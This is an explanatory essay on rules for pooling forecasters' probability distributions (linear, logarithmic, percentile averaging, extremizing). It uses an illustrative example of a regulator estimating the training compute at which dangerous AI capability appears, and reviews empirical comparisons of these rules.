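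If the regulator dropped the expert and pooled the other two sources equally, the chance that dangerous training compute is at or below 10^25 would fall from 7.9% to 0.5%. If the regulator kept the expert, but the expert's standard deviation were a factor of 10 instead of 100 around the same median, the chance would fall to 2.6%. The linear pool's result here therefore depends mostly on how uncertain one person claims to be, and a regulator who uses it should spend most of the available effort on questioning that person.

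### Merging outcomes before or after pooling

A regulator who only wants to know the chance of an onset at or below 10^25 FLOP could pool the full distributions and then add up the probability at or below 10^25, or could first reduce each source to two outcomes, "at or below 10^25" and "above", and pool those. The linear pool gives 7.9% either way. Similarly, if each source gave a joint forecast of onset compute and year of arrival, the regulator could discard the year before or after pooling and get the same distribution over compute.

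Statisticians call this the marginalization property. Elkin and Pettigrew explain that it is equivalent to requiring the pooled probability of an event to depend only on the sources' probabilities for that event. They also report a theorem from the early 1980s that linear pools are the only rules that meet this requirement and also preserve any probability shared by all the sources. The logarithmic pool, for instance, does not have the marginalization property.

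The property is useful for caps, which depend only on the low end of the distribution. Moving some of the anchor model's probability from 10^35 FLOP to 10^45 would leave the linear pool's low end unchanged. Dividing the scale into finer or coarser ranges doesn't change the pooled risk of a cap either.

The linear pool fails some other proposed tests. One is that updating on new evidence and then pooling should give the same result as pooling and then updating. With fixed weights, the linear pool passes only in special cases, such as when one source has all the weight. Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that this is a serious fault. In their example, two people at a racetrack disagree about whether a horse won yesterday. When they learn that it did, the one who expected the win should get more weight. If they started with equal weights and had given the win probabilities of 80% and 20%, changing the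 weights to 0.8 and 0.2 makes the two results agree. Bayesian model averaging adjusts weights in this way.

Averaging probabilities can also make two events correlated when every source treats them as independent. Suppose one source gives an 80% chance to an onset below 10^26 and an 80% chance to fast algorithmic progress, a second source gives each a 20% chance, and both treat the two events as independent. The chance that both happen is 64% under the first source and 4% under the second, which averages to 34%. But the pool gives each event a 50% chance, so the joint chance would be 25% if they were independent. Elkin and Pettigrew treat this as a real problem, because a group acting on such probabilities can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. If the sources are rival models, however, the correlation makes sense, because seeing fast algorithmic progress is a reason to trust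 the first source more, and that source also gives a high probability to an early onset. The problem hardly affects a cap derived from onset compute alone.

### Too wide, and sometimes with several peaks

A linear pool is wider than its members are on average. Its variance (the square of the standard deviation) has two parts:

pool variance = average of the sources' variances + variance of the sources' means

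For the illustrative sources, the first part is (9 + 0.64 + 4) / 3, or 4.5, and the second is 5.4. The total of 9.9 corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.2 orders of magnitude, which is larger than even the anchor model's 3. Over half of the pool's variance comes from disagreement between the sources.

When the sources' distributions are far apart relative to their widths, the pool has several peaks. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) combines two forecasts of disease cases, one centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10 and one on 120 with a standard deviation of 5. The linear pool has a peak at each centre and a dip between them. One should expect this shape if one of two rival models is right and neither gives much probability to the values in between. The illustrative pool has a single peak, near 10^28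 FLOP, with long shoulders on both sides.

The more serious objection to the linear pool is that it is underconfident. A source is calibrated if events it gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. The average of calibrated sources is generally not calibrated. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening, and two forecasters each see a separate, independent clue that points the right way 80% of the time. Each forecaster then correctly gives a probability of either 80% or 20%. When both give 80%, the linear pool is also 80%, but the event happens 94% of the time (0.64 out of 0.68). The pool is too low because averaging doesn't account for the forecasters having reached the same view from different evidence.

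Ranjan and Gneiting proved a general version of this for yes-or-no events in 2010. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extended it to whole distributions. If the members are calibrated and differ from one another, their linear pool is too wide, so outcomes land near its middle more often than its probabilities imply.

They also ran a simulation in which three calibrated forecasters each knew one shared fact and one private fact about the outcome. The forecasters' standard deviations were between 1.7 and 1.8, while the pool's was typically 1.9, even though the pool drew on more information than any of them had. This underconfidence made the pool's score worse than it could have been, but the pool still scored better than every single forecaster.

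### A correction that needs past outcomes

Gneiting and Ranjan correct the width with a beta-transformed linear pool. They pass the pooled cumulative probability through an S-shaped or reverse S-shaped curve:

G(x) = B(F(x))

B is the cumulative probability of a beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. When both equal 1, B leaves probabilities unchanged. The curve thins the tails when both are above 1 and thickens them when both are below 1. With α = β = 2, the curve is B(u) = 3u² − 2u³, so the illustrative 7.9% at or below 10^25 FLOP becomes 1.8%. In their simulation, the best values were about 1.5, which would turn 7.9% into 3.7%. Setting both parameters to 0.5 would turn 7.9% into 18%.

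So the correction can change the estimated risk by a factor of ten, depending on its parameters. Gneiting and Ranjan estimated theirs from 500 simulated cases with known outcomes. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, let the curve change over time and tested it on exchange rates and US inflation, for which new outcomes keep arriving. They show that the ideal curve depends on where past outcomes fell within the pooled forecasts, and that a badly chosen curve can make a forecast worse.

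Nobody has a list of past onsets of dangerous AI from which to fit α and β. Even the direction of the correction is unclear, because the theorem assumes calibrated members. When members are too narrow, the linear pool's extra width can be an advantage, which Gneiting and Ranjan think helps explain why the pool has been successful in practice. The illustrative trend extrapolation is too narrow. Thinning the low end because of a theorem that assumes calibration would therefore be hard to defend.

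The regulator can trim without data on past outcomes, by discarding the highest and lowest cumulative probabilities at each level of compute and averaging the rest. Howerton and colleagues recommend considering this when the sources' centres are far apart and the pool looks underconfident. With only three sources, trimming leaves the middle value, which at 10^25 FLOP is the anchor model's 1.0%. This protects against a single careless expert, but it also removes the only source that gives a high probability of early onset, purely because the other two give lower ones.

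### Averaging the percentiles

Instead of fixing a level of compute and averaging the probabilities, one can fix a probability and average the levels of compute. The sources' 5th percentiles are 27.1, 26.7 and 23.2 on the log scale. Their average is 25.7, so the 5th percentile of the combined distribution is 10^25.7 FLOP. In general,

Q(p) = w₁ × Q₁(p) + w₂ × Q₂(p) + w₃ × Q₃(p)

where Q₁(p) is the first source's percentile for probability p. On a chart with compute along the bottom and cumulative probability up the side, the linear pool averages the heights of the curves, and percentile averaging averages their positions from left to right. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) accordingly calls the two methods vertical and horizontal averaging. The horizontal one goes back to a biologist named Vincent, who used it in 1912 according to *Flexible Model Aggregation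 for Quantile Regression* (2021), and some statisticians call it Vincentization.

When all the sources are normal curves, averaging their percentiles gives another normal curve, whose median and standard deviation are the averages of theirs. For the illustrative sources, the median is (32 + 28 + 26.5) / 3, or 28.8, and the standard deviation is (3 + 0.8 + 2) / 3, or 1.9. A cap at 10^25 FLOP is then 1.98 standard deviations below the median, so it has a 2.4% chance of being too high.

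| Illustrative example, equal weights | Linear pool | Percentile averaging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st percentile (log10 FLOP) | 22.7 | 24.3 |
| 5th percentile | 24.4 | 25.7 |
| 10th percentile | 25.4 | 26.4 |
| Median | 28.2 | 28.8 |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Chance at or below 10^24 | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Chance at or below 10^25 | 7.9% | 2.4% |
| Chance at or below 10^26 | 14.3% | 7.1% |

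Both distributions have a mean of 28.8, but percentile averaging gives a much narrower one because it leaves out the part of the linear pool's variance that comes from disagreement between sources. In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) proves that the variance of a percentile average is never greater than the average of the sources' variances and doesn't depend on how far apart the sources are. Three forecasters whose medians differ by ten orders of magnitude produce a curve exactly as wide as three who agree on the median, provided their own widths are the same. Cooke warns that this encourages overconfidence, and found signs of it in many past expert studies.

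Percentile averaging has a strange consequence for caps. Suppose new work moved the anchor model's median from 10^32 to 10^42 FLOP and left everything else unchanged. Percentile averaging would shift the whole combined curve upward, cutting the chance of an onset at or below 10^25 FLOP from 2.4% to 0.01%. The linear pool's figure would barely change, from 7.9% to 7.6%. The expert's reasons for worrying about 10^25 would be the same as before, and it is hard to see why a higher anchor-model median should cancel them.

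Percentile averages also depend on the scale. Averaging the 5th percentiles in FLOP rather than log FLOP gives about 5 × 10^26, roughly ten times higher than 10^25.7. The log scale is surely the better choice here, but the linear pool doesn't require choosing a scale.

### Noise around one answer, or rival answers

Howerton and colleagues argue that when past outcomes can't settle which rule is better, the choice should depend on why the sources disagree. The linear pool keeps the disagreement because each source may describe a different possible future. Percentile averaging cancels it, which makes sense if all the sources are estimating the same distribution and each gets the width about right but is shifted slightly by chance.

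Some real disagreements are of the second kind. Two analysts who fit a line to the same benchmark scores may get somewhat different medians because one left out a few models. Their curves don't describe separate possibilities, so a linear pool would add width for no good reason. Percentile averaging is also defensible when the sources' distributions are too wide. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* points out that even when the linear pool is overconfident, the percentile average may be the better forecast because of its shape.

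The three illustrative sources seem to give rival answers rather than noisy versions of one distribution. The expert gives only a 0.3% chance to an onset above 10^32 FLOP, while half of the anchor model's probability lies there. The anchor model is based on the brain, the trend extrapolation on recent progress, and the expert's estimate on a judgment that may include considerations the other two leave out. The linear pool is therefore more suitable than averaging percentiles, and its 7.9% is the better starting figure for a cap at 10^25 FLOP. A regulator with several sources in each model family could reasonably average percentiles among analysts who share a method, then average probabilities across the methods.

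## The logarithmic pool

The linear pool adds the sources' densities together, each multiplied by its weight. The logarithmic pool multiplies the densities together, each raised to the power of its weight:

f(x) = k × f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂ × f₃(x)^w₃

The weights again add up to one, and k is the constant that brings the total probability to 100%. With equal weights, the pooled density at each level of compute is proportional to the geometric mean of the three densities, which is the cube root of their product. The pool is called logarithmic because the logarithm of the pooled density is the weighted average of the logarithms of the sources' densities, plus a constant.

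For a yes-or-no question, the logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the sources' odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If one source gives a 10% chance that a cap is too high and another gives 0.1%, the odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 999. Their geometric mean is about 1 to 95, a probability of 1.0%, whereas the linear pool gives 5.05%.

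### Why a narrow source dominates

With normal curves, the pool can be worked out by hand. The logarithm of a normal density raised to the power w is

−w × (x − m)² / (2s²) + constant.

Adding three expressions of this kind gives another quadratic in x, so the logarithmic pool of normal curves is itself a normal curve. Comparing the terms in x² and in x gives its standard deviation s and its median m:

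1/s² = w₁/s₁² + w₂/s₂² + w₃/s₃²

m = s² × (w₁m₁/s₁² + w₂m₂/s₂² + w₃m₃/s₃²)

Precision is one over the variance. The pool's precision is the weighted average of the sources' precisions, and each source's influence on the pooled median is proportional to its weight times its precision. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* that covariance intersection, a technique for combining estimates from several sensors, is an instance of the same rule.

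In the illustrative example, the precisions are 0.11 for the anchor model, 1.56 for the trend extrapolation and 0.25 for the expert. Each has a nominal weight of one third, but their actual shares in the pooled median are 6%, 81% and 13%. The median is therefore 0.06 × 32 + 0.81 × 28 + 0.13 × 26.5, or about 28.0. The average precision is 0.64, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.25 orders of magnitude.

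| Illustrative example, equal weights | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st percentile (log10 FLOP) | 22.7 | 25.1 |
| 5th percentile | 24.4 | 26.0 |
| 10th percentile | 25.4 | 26.4 |
| Median | 28.2 | 28.0 |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 1.25 |
| Chance at or below 10^24 | 3.6% | 0.06% |
| Chance at or below 10^25 | 7.9% | 0.75% |
| Chance at or below 10^26 | 14.3% | 5.2% |

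The two rules give nearly the same median but differ by a factor of ten on a cap at 10^25 FLOP. As with percentile averaging, the width of the logarithmic pool doesn't depend on how far apart the sources' medians are. The logarithmic pool is narrower than the percentile average because it averages precisions, so the narrowest source has the most influence on its width as well as its median.

That source is the trend extrapolation, whose standard deviation of 0.8 is the least trustworthy number in the example because it was calculated as if uncertain inputs were known. Doubling it to 1.6 would raise the logarithmic pool's chance of an onset at or below 10^25 from 0.75% to 6.1%, and halving it to 0.4 would lower the chance to 0.0004%. The linear pool would give 8.9% and 7.9% in the same two cases. A regulator who uses the linear pool should question the expert most closely, but one who uses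 the logarithmic pool should start with the source that has the narrowest distribution.

### The veto

A source can nearly remove a region from the logarithmic pool by assigning very little density to that region. At 10^24 FLOP, the expert's density is 46% of its peak, but the trend extrapolation's is about 270,000 times below its peak. Raising that factor to the power of one third reduces it to 65, which is still enough to outweigh the expert's density.

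If one source's density is zero at some point, the pool's density is also zero there, however small that source's weight. Suppose the analyst behind the trend extrapolation set its density to zero below 10^26 FLOP because models of that size have not proved dangerous. The pool would then give no probability to an onset below 10^26, whatever the expert thought, even if the regulator reduced the trend extrapolation's weight to 1%. If two sources' ranges don't overlap, the product is zero everywhere and the pool is undefined. For this reason, Koliander and colleagues restrict the rule to densities that are positive over the whole range. Replacing a zero with a tiny density avoids the breakdown, but the result then depends on how tiny it is. With a weight of one third, choosing 10^−12 instead of 10^−6 lowers the product at that point by a factor of 100.

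The linear pool has no veto, and a mathematical result from Koliander and colleagues helps to explain this difference. Both pools minimize the average divergence from the sources, but they measure divergence in opposite directions. The linear pool's measure heavily penalizes giving almost no probability to something a source considers possible, while the logarithmic pool's measure heavily penalizes giving probability to something a source has almost ruled out. For a regulator worried about overlooking an early onset, the first mistake is more serious.

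The veto can also produce a compromise that every source considers improbable. De Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2021), in *Combining probability distributions*, prove that if every source's density is log-concave (a class of single-peaked curves that includes the normal), so is the logarithmic pool, and that no other pooling rule guarantees this. Suppose one source is centred on 10^26 FLOP and another on 10^34, each with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Their equal-weight logarithmic pool is centred on 10^30 and gives a 95% chance to an onset between 10^28 and 10^32, although each source gives that range only about 2%. The middle is a reasonable guess if the two are noisy measurements of one quantity, but if they are rival theories, the answer is more likely to be near one of the two original estimates.

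### Updating before or after pooling

The best-known argument for the logarithmic pool concerns new evidence. Let L(x) be the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the onset were at x. By Bayes' rule, each source updates by multiplying its density by L(x) and rescaling. Leaving out the rescaling constants, the pool of the updated densities is

(L × f₁)^w₁ × (L × f₂)^w₂ × (L × f₃)^w₃ = L^(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) × f₁^w₁ × f₂^w₂ × f₃^w₃

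= L × f₁^w₁ × f₂^w₂ × f₃^w₃

because the weights add up to one. The last line is the original pool updated on the same evidence, so the order makes no difference. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, credit the name for this property, external Bayesianity, to Madansky. The idea, as Madansky's *Externally Bayesian Groups* has it, is that the group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian.

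If tests established that the onset in the illustrative example lies above 10^25 FLOP, the logarithmic pool would give a 4.4% chance that it lies at or below 10^26, whether the regulator pools the sources before or after they update on the test results. The linear pool would give 7.0% if the regulator pools first and 8.2% if the sources update first and keep their equal weights.

*A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proved that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only formula with this property. The conditions matter because the pool also keeps the property when it is multiplied by a fixed positive function of x, such as one representing the regulator's own opinion, and rescaled.

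External Bayesianity is convenient because a regulator can update a published pool without going back to the sources. It is a weaker reason to believe the result than it looks, because with fixed weights it requires the regulator to learn nothing about the sources from the evidence. The expert had given a 22.7% chance to the range that the tests ruled out, and the trend extrapolation had given it almost none, so the tests are also mild evidence that the trend extrapolation is more reliable. If the regulator adjusts the weights accordingly, as in the racetrack example, the linear pool gives 7.0% whether the regulator updates before or after pooling, but the order starts to matter for the logarithmic pool.

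### The answer depends on how the outcomes are divided

The logarithmic pool lacks the marginalization property, so a regulator who merges outcomes before pooling gets a different result from one who merges them afterwards. Pettigrew and Weisberg explain in *Geometric Pooling* that the geometric pool is defined only for a specified partition, a particular way of dividing up the possibilities.

The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three events, A, B and C, exactly one of which must happen. The first of three experts gives A 50% and the other two events 25% each. The second favours B in the same way, and the third favours C. Pooling the odds for "A or not A" gives A 32.5%. By symmetry, B and C get the same, so the probabilities add up to 97.5%. Pooling the experts' full distributions instead gives each event one third after rescaling. The post's author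 objects in the discussion that the probability of A shouldn't rise predictably just because someone also asked about B and C.

The same thing happens with a cap. In the illustrative example, pooling the full curves and then adding up the probability at or below 10^25 FLOP gives 0.75%. Reducing each source to "at or below 10^25" or "above" and taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.63%. The gap is small here, but it can be much larger when the sources have different curves. Anyone who reports a logarithmic pool should therefore state which outcomes they pooled.

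No formula can fix this defect without losing something else. Koliander and colleagues show that the only rule with both the marginalization property and external Bayesianity is dictatorship, which uses one source's distribution and discards the others.

### When the logarithmic pool is the less cautious rule, and when it isn't

So far the logarithmic pool has given much lower risks than the linear pool, partly because the most confident source happens to have a high median. Suppose new data moved the trend extrapolation's median from 10^28 to 10^26 FLOP and left its width and the other two sources unchanged.

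| Illustrative example, chance at or below 10^25 FLOP | Trend median 10^28 | Trend median 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool | 7.9% | 11.4% |
| Logarithmic pool of the full curves | 0.75% | 12.9% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.63% | 6.5% |

The logarithmic pool moves with its most precise member. Its median falls from 10^28.0 to 10^26.4, and its probability of an onset at or below 10^25 rises seventeenfold, ending up higher than the linear pool's. The linear pool moves much less because the trend extrapolation supplies only a third of its probability.

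The reversal holds only above about 10^24.6 FLOP, where the two cumulative curves cross. At 10^24 FLOP, the logarithmic pool gives 2.7% and the linear pool 3.9%. The linear pool has more probability below the crossing because it contains a third of the expert's curve, which is wider than the whole logarithmic pool. A government that accepts a 10% chance of setting the cap too high would therefore set a slightly lower cap with the logarithmic pool, but one that accepts only a 1% chance would set a lower cap with the linear pool.

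It also does not occur when the regulator pools only yes-or-no probabilities. The geometric mean of the odds gives 6.5%, half the figure from the full curves. When every source gives an event less than a 50% chance, this method can never produce a higher probability than the plain average. Most of the gap comes from the anchor model, which gives a 99% chance to an onset above 10^25. In the yes-or-no version, all of that 99% counts in favour of "above". In the full curves, most of it lies far above 10^26, where the trend extrapolation has almost no density, so pooling removes nearly all of it.

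### What the scoring rule has to do with it

Part of the case for the logarithmic pool comes from proper scoring rules, which are formulas that reward forecasters so that they expect to score best by stating the probabilities they actually believe. The two best-known are the quadratic and logarithmic rules. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred.

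*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) derives a pooling rule from each scoring rule. For a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives probability p gets one score if the event happens and another if it doesn't. The pooling rule averages the difference between these two scores across the sources, then returns the probability that would produce that average. Under the quadratic scoring rule, the difference is 4p − 2, which is linear in p, so averaging it is the same as averaging the probabilities and gives the linear pool. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the difference is log p − log(1 − p), the logarithm of the odds, and averaging it gives the logarithmic pool.

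Neyman and Roughgarden consider a contractor who knows nothing about the subject, is paid under a scoring rule, and pays a panel of experts under the same rule in proportion to their weights. They prove that reporting the matching pool maximises the contractor's worst-case profit and makes that profit the same whatever happens.

For example, if two equally weighted experts give 1% and 20% for the chance that a cap is too high, the logarithmic pool is 4.8%. Under the logarithmic score, it beats the experts' average score by 0.07 whether or not the cap turns out to be too high. The linear pool, 10.5%, beats that average by 0.85 if the cap is too high but by only 0.006 if it isn't. The logarithmic pool therefore has the larger minimum improvement, but a regulator who considers a missed danger far worse than a false alarm has little reason to want the same improvement in both cases.

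Neyman and Roughgarden also treat the choice of scoring rule as a value judgment. Choosing the logarithmic rule means treating 1% and 0.1% as quite different probabilities, while choosing the quadratic rule means treating them as almost the same. This seems to favour the logarithmic pool for caps, since a government with a 1% tolerance cares about the difference. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues, however, that decisions depend on the probabilities themselves. If one source gives a catastrophe a 3% chance, the expected harm depends mainly on whether that source is right, and hardly at all on whether another source gives 0.01% or 0.0000001%.

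### Extreme forecasts and what lies behind them

A more direct argument for the logarithmic pool is that the linear pool wastes information. If the second source in the example of 10% and 0.1% had given 0.001% instead, the plain average would have stayed at about 5%, while the geometric mean of the odds would have fallen from 1.0% to 0.1%. If forecasters only make extreme claims when they have strong evidence, the pool should respond to those claims.

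One participant in the discussion of the forum post describes a simulation in which several calibrated forecasters each observe the same developing situation at a random moment, without knowing how late it is. Those who look later know more and, on average, give more extreme probabilities. Averaging the log odds gives these forecasters more influence, and over a wide range of settings it did better than averaging the probabilities.

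Pettigrew and Weisberg give a case in which the logarithmic pool does well with whole distributions. Two people start with the same opinion about a coin's bias, and each then tosses it 100 times. One sees 70 heads and the other 30. Their combined 100 heads in 200 tosses strongly suggest a fair coin. The linear pool of their new opinions has two peaks, with a dip where the answer probably lies. The logarithmic pool has a single peak in the right place, but it is too wide, as if the pair had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses. Multiplying the densities with exponents of 1 instead of 1/2 would count all 200 tosses, but it risks counting shared evidence more than once. Pettigrew and Weisberg call geometric pooling "a mixed bag" overall.

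The coin example resembles two teams estimating the same scaling curve from separate sets of models. The logarithmic pool is a good choice in that case, provided that the width of each team's stated distribution reflects how much data the team has. If all the sources treat two quantities as independent, the logarithmic pool also keeps them independent. In the earlier example, one source gave an 80% chance to an early onset and an 80% chance to fast algorithms, and the other gave 20% to each. The logarithmic pool gives a 25% chance that both happen, while the linear pool gave 34%.

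Dietrich and List conclude in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that linear pooling may be justifiable on procedural grounds but not as a way to get closer to the truth. That seems too strong when the sources are rival models, since the linear pool then follows from the rules of probability.

An extreme probability does not always come from better evidence. The forum post imagines two experts on the next twenty flips of a coin. One gives every possible sequence the same chance, about one in a million. The other gives 10% to one particular sequence. The second expert's probability is far less extreme, yet only that expert claims to know something unusual about the coin. In the discussion, one reader offers a lottery as a counterexample to averaging probabilities. Nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in ten, so the average is an absurd 1%. Another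 reader replies by asking for the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people work out a tiny probability from the length of the sequence, while the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the Covid-19 virus. The numbers are the same in both stories, so any formula that uses only the numbers gives the same answer for both.

A compute cap could easily be in the second situation. An expert inside an AI company may have seen a training method that makes small runs far more capable, while an analyst who extrapolates published scores can't know about it. The analyst's curve then gives almost no density to an early onset, and in the logarithmic pool this ignorance counts as strong evidence against the expert. In the illustrative example, the expert's 22.7% at 10^25 FLOP becomes 0.75%. If the three sources are rival answers, the chance can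 be that low only if the expert has at most a 3.3% probability of being right (0.75 divided by 22.7), although the regulator gave the expert a weight of one third.

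## How pooling rules have performed in practice

Each pooling rule is right under some assumption about how the sources relate to the truth. Researchers have compared the rules on questions with known answers, from geopolitical events to the spread of Covid-19, and the ranking changes from one test to the next. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) reviews the literature and finds no consensus on a best rule. But for forecasts of a single number, *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers have struggled for fifty years to beat simple averages with more elaborate schemes.

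### Geopolitical questions and extremizing

The best-known evidence for the geometric mean of the odds comes from Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*. More than 1,300 forecasters gave probabilities for 69 geopolitical events. The formula that did best takes the geometric mean of their odds and raises it to a power:

pooled odds = (geometric mean of the sources' odds)^a

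An exponent a above 1 pushes the pooled probability away from 50%, which is called extremizing. The earlier example, in which two forecasters each see a separate clue and say 80%, shows why this can help. Each forecaster's odds are 4 to 1, and with a = 2 the pooled odds become 16 to 1, or 94%, which is the correct answer. If both had seen the same clue, the correct exponent would be 1. The correct exponent therefore depends on how much separate evidence the forecasters have.

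According to the forum post *Aggregating forecasts*, the formula beat the mean, the median, the logarithmic pool and the beta-transformed linear pool, and the best exponent was between 1.161 and 3.921. Turner et al. (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, got a similar result by correcting each forecaster's probabilities before averaging the log odds. This improved the score by 26.7% over simple averaging and did better on 86% of the problems.

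That range of exponents is too wide to be useful for setting a cap. In the illustrative example, the geometric mean of the odds gives a 0.63% chance of an onset at or below 10^25 FLOP. An exponent of 1.161 lowers this to 0.28%, and an exponent of 3.921 lowers it to about one in 400 million. Extremizing always reduces a pooled risk that starts below 50%, so a regulator who used an exponent from geopolitical forecasting would make the cap look safer on the basis of unrelated questions.

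These studies measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). It is a form of the quadratic scoring rule, so it barely distinguishes 1% from 0.1%. Saying 0.1% when the real chance is 1% worsens a forecaster's score by only 0.00008 on average, while saying 60% when the real chance is 70% worsens it by 0.01, over a hundred times as much. The geopolitical results are therefore mostly about mid-range probabilities, and they come from people who could learn from their mistakes as events resolved.

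### Economic and epidemic forecasts

The best evidence for averaging the percentiles of whole distributions comes from economics. In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler used GDP growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of economists in the United States. The percentile average beat the linear pool both when the linear pool was overconfident and when it was underconfident.

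These economists answer nearly the same questions every quarter, soon learn how far off they were, and work largely from the same published statistics, so much of their disagreement is probably noise around one answer. The survey's probability questions are about calendar years, so several decades of surveys yield only a few dozen outcomes for each variable, of which one or two would fall below a correct 5th percentile.

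A different rule, the trimmed linear pool, did best in the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub. In each of the hub's 14 published rounds, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths up to a year ahead, under stated assumptions about factors such as vaccination and new variants. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) compared the trimmed pool with an untrimmed one and with the median of the teams' percentiles. The trimmed pool's 95% intervals for cases contained the outcome 79% of the time, against 40% for a typical single model.

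Even the best-scoring pool missed 21% of the outcomes when it should have missed 5%. The untrimmed pool is usually wider and would probably have missed fewer, but the score used to rank the methods also penalises width. A regulator who cares mainly about the tail could reasonably prefer the untrimmed pool.

The evaluation also excludes the weeks after an unforeseen variant of the virus became dominant. Such variants overturned the teams' assumptions in seven of the 14 rounds. Excluding those weeks makes sense for judging how well the models worked when their assumptions held. For a compute cap, however, the equivalent of an unforeseen variant would be a new training method that makes small runs dangerous, and a regulator needs the low end of the estimate to cover that possibility.

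A sister project, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, collected forecasts for the next one to four weeks, so its teams got quick feedback. *Mixture distributions for probabilistic forecasts of disease outbreaks* (2023) notes that these forecasts give no values below the 1st percentile or above the 99th. Comparisons based on them therefore can't show which pooling rule is best outside that range. One such comparison is *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022), which measures other methods against an equally weighted median.

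A simulation helps to explain why economics and epidemics favour different rules. Howerton and colleagues, who recommend choosing a rule by why the sources disagree, had four models predict invented outbreaks. When the models disagreed about whether immunity fades, the linear pool gave better forecasts of total cases for 84% of the simulated outcomes. Fading immunity hardly affects the size of the first peak, which percentile averaging forecast better for 54% of outcomes. This rose to 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates, so that their differences were like noise. The researchers built both the models and the outcomes, so the simulation can't show which kind of disagreement a real set of sources has.

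### Expert panels

The tests closest to the onset question come from Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology who has collected data from more than a hundred expert panels. A typical panel has 11 experts, who give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for quantities in their own field and for about 14 test questions whose answers are known or will become known. The experts normally answer each question once, so they can't improve through feedback.

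Cooke (2022) tested whether the true answers in 49 panels fell between the pooled percentiles as often as they should. At the 5% significance level, the test rejected percentile averaging in 28 panels, the equally weighted linear pool in two, and a pool weighted by performance on the test questions in three. A perfectly calibrated method would fail in two or three of the 49 by chance. Percentile averaging gave the narrowest distributions but was less accurate.

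This is the strongest evidence for using the linear pool to set a cap, because the test includes the 5th percentile and the experts faced unfamiliar questions without feedback. The 49 panels provide roughly 700 outcomes, of which about 35 should fall below a correct 5th percentile. But the test treats both tails alike and also covers the middle, so it doesn't show that the linear pool's lower tail in particular was right. It also doesn't cover the 1st percentile, which the experts never gave.

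In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) analyzed the errors in 10,189 expert forecasts of 586 quantities from 40 large panels. The average error, measured relative to the true value, never settled as he added more forecasts, because ever larger errors kept turning up. In one case, the average of a panel's medians was wrong by eight orders of magnitude.

Averaging the experts' medians was barely better than picking an expert at random. Across the 49 panels, the averaged medians had a mean error of 1,472 times the true value. Pooling the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the pool reduced the mean error to 3.8 times the true value. Much of this gap probably comes from averaging on the ordinary scale, where one huge number dominates the average, so it isn't a fair guide to how well averaging percentiles of log FLOP would work. The gap does show how much information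 a regulator loses by asking experts only for a best guess.

The experts on a panel also tended to err together. Cooke recorded where each true value fell within each expert's distribution, and these positions had an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. The correlation was much lower for whether the true value fell outside an expert's 90% range. So experts often put their medians on the same wrong side of the truth, but some of them usually had ranges wide enough to include it, and a linear pool keeps some of that width. Agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel performed, so a regulator shouldn't narrow a distribution just because the experts' medians are close together.

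### Why the tests say little about a 1% risk

| Test | Resolved outcomes | Could forecasters learn? | What it mostly tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satopää and colleagues | 69 events | Yes, as events resolved | Middling probabilities |
| *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* | A few dozen years at most | Yes, every quarter | Centre |
| Howerton and colleagues (scenario hub) | Weekly counts from one pandemic | Yes, between rounds | Centre and 95% intervals |
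| Cooke (2022) | About 700 quantities | No | 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles |

Checking a stated risk of 1% directly requires many separate cases with that risk. If the event never happens in 299 such cases, one can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. With 69 cases, an event that has a 1% chance each time has a 50% chance of never happening, so its absence can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

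The onset of a dangerous capability happens only once. Suppose a regulator gives equal credence to two estimates of the probability that the onset is at or below 10^25 FLOP, 7.9% from the linear pool and 0.75% from the logarithmic pool. If tests later establish that the onset is higher, the regulator's credence in the logarithmic pool should rise from 50% to only 52%, because the two pools gave that result similar probabilities (92.1% and 99.25%). An onset at or below 10^25 FLOP would raise the credence in the linear pool to 91%, but by then the cap would already have failed.

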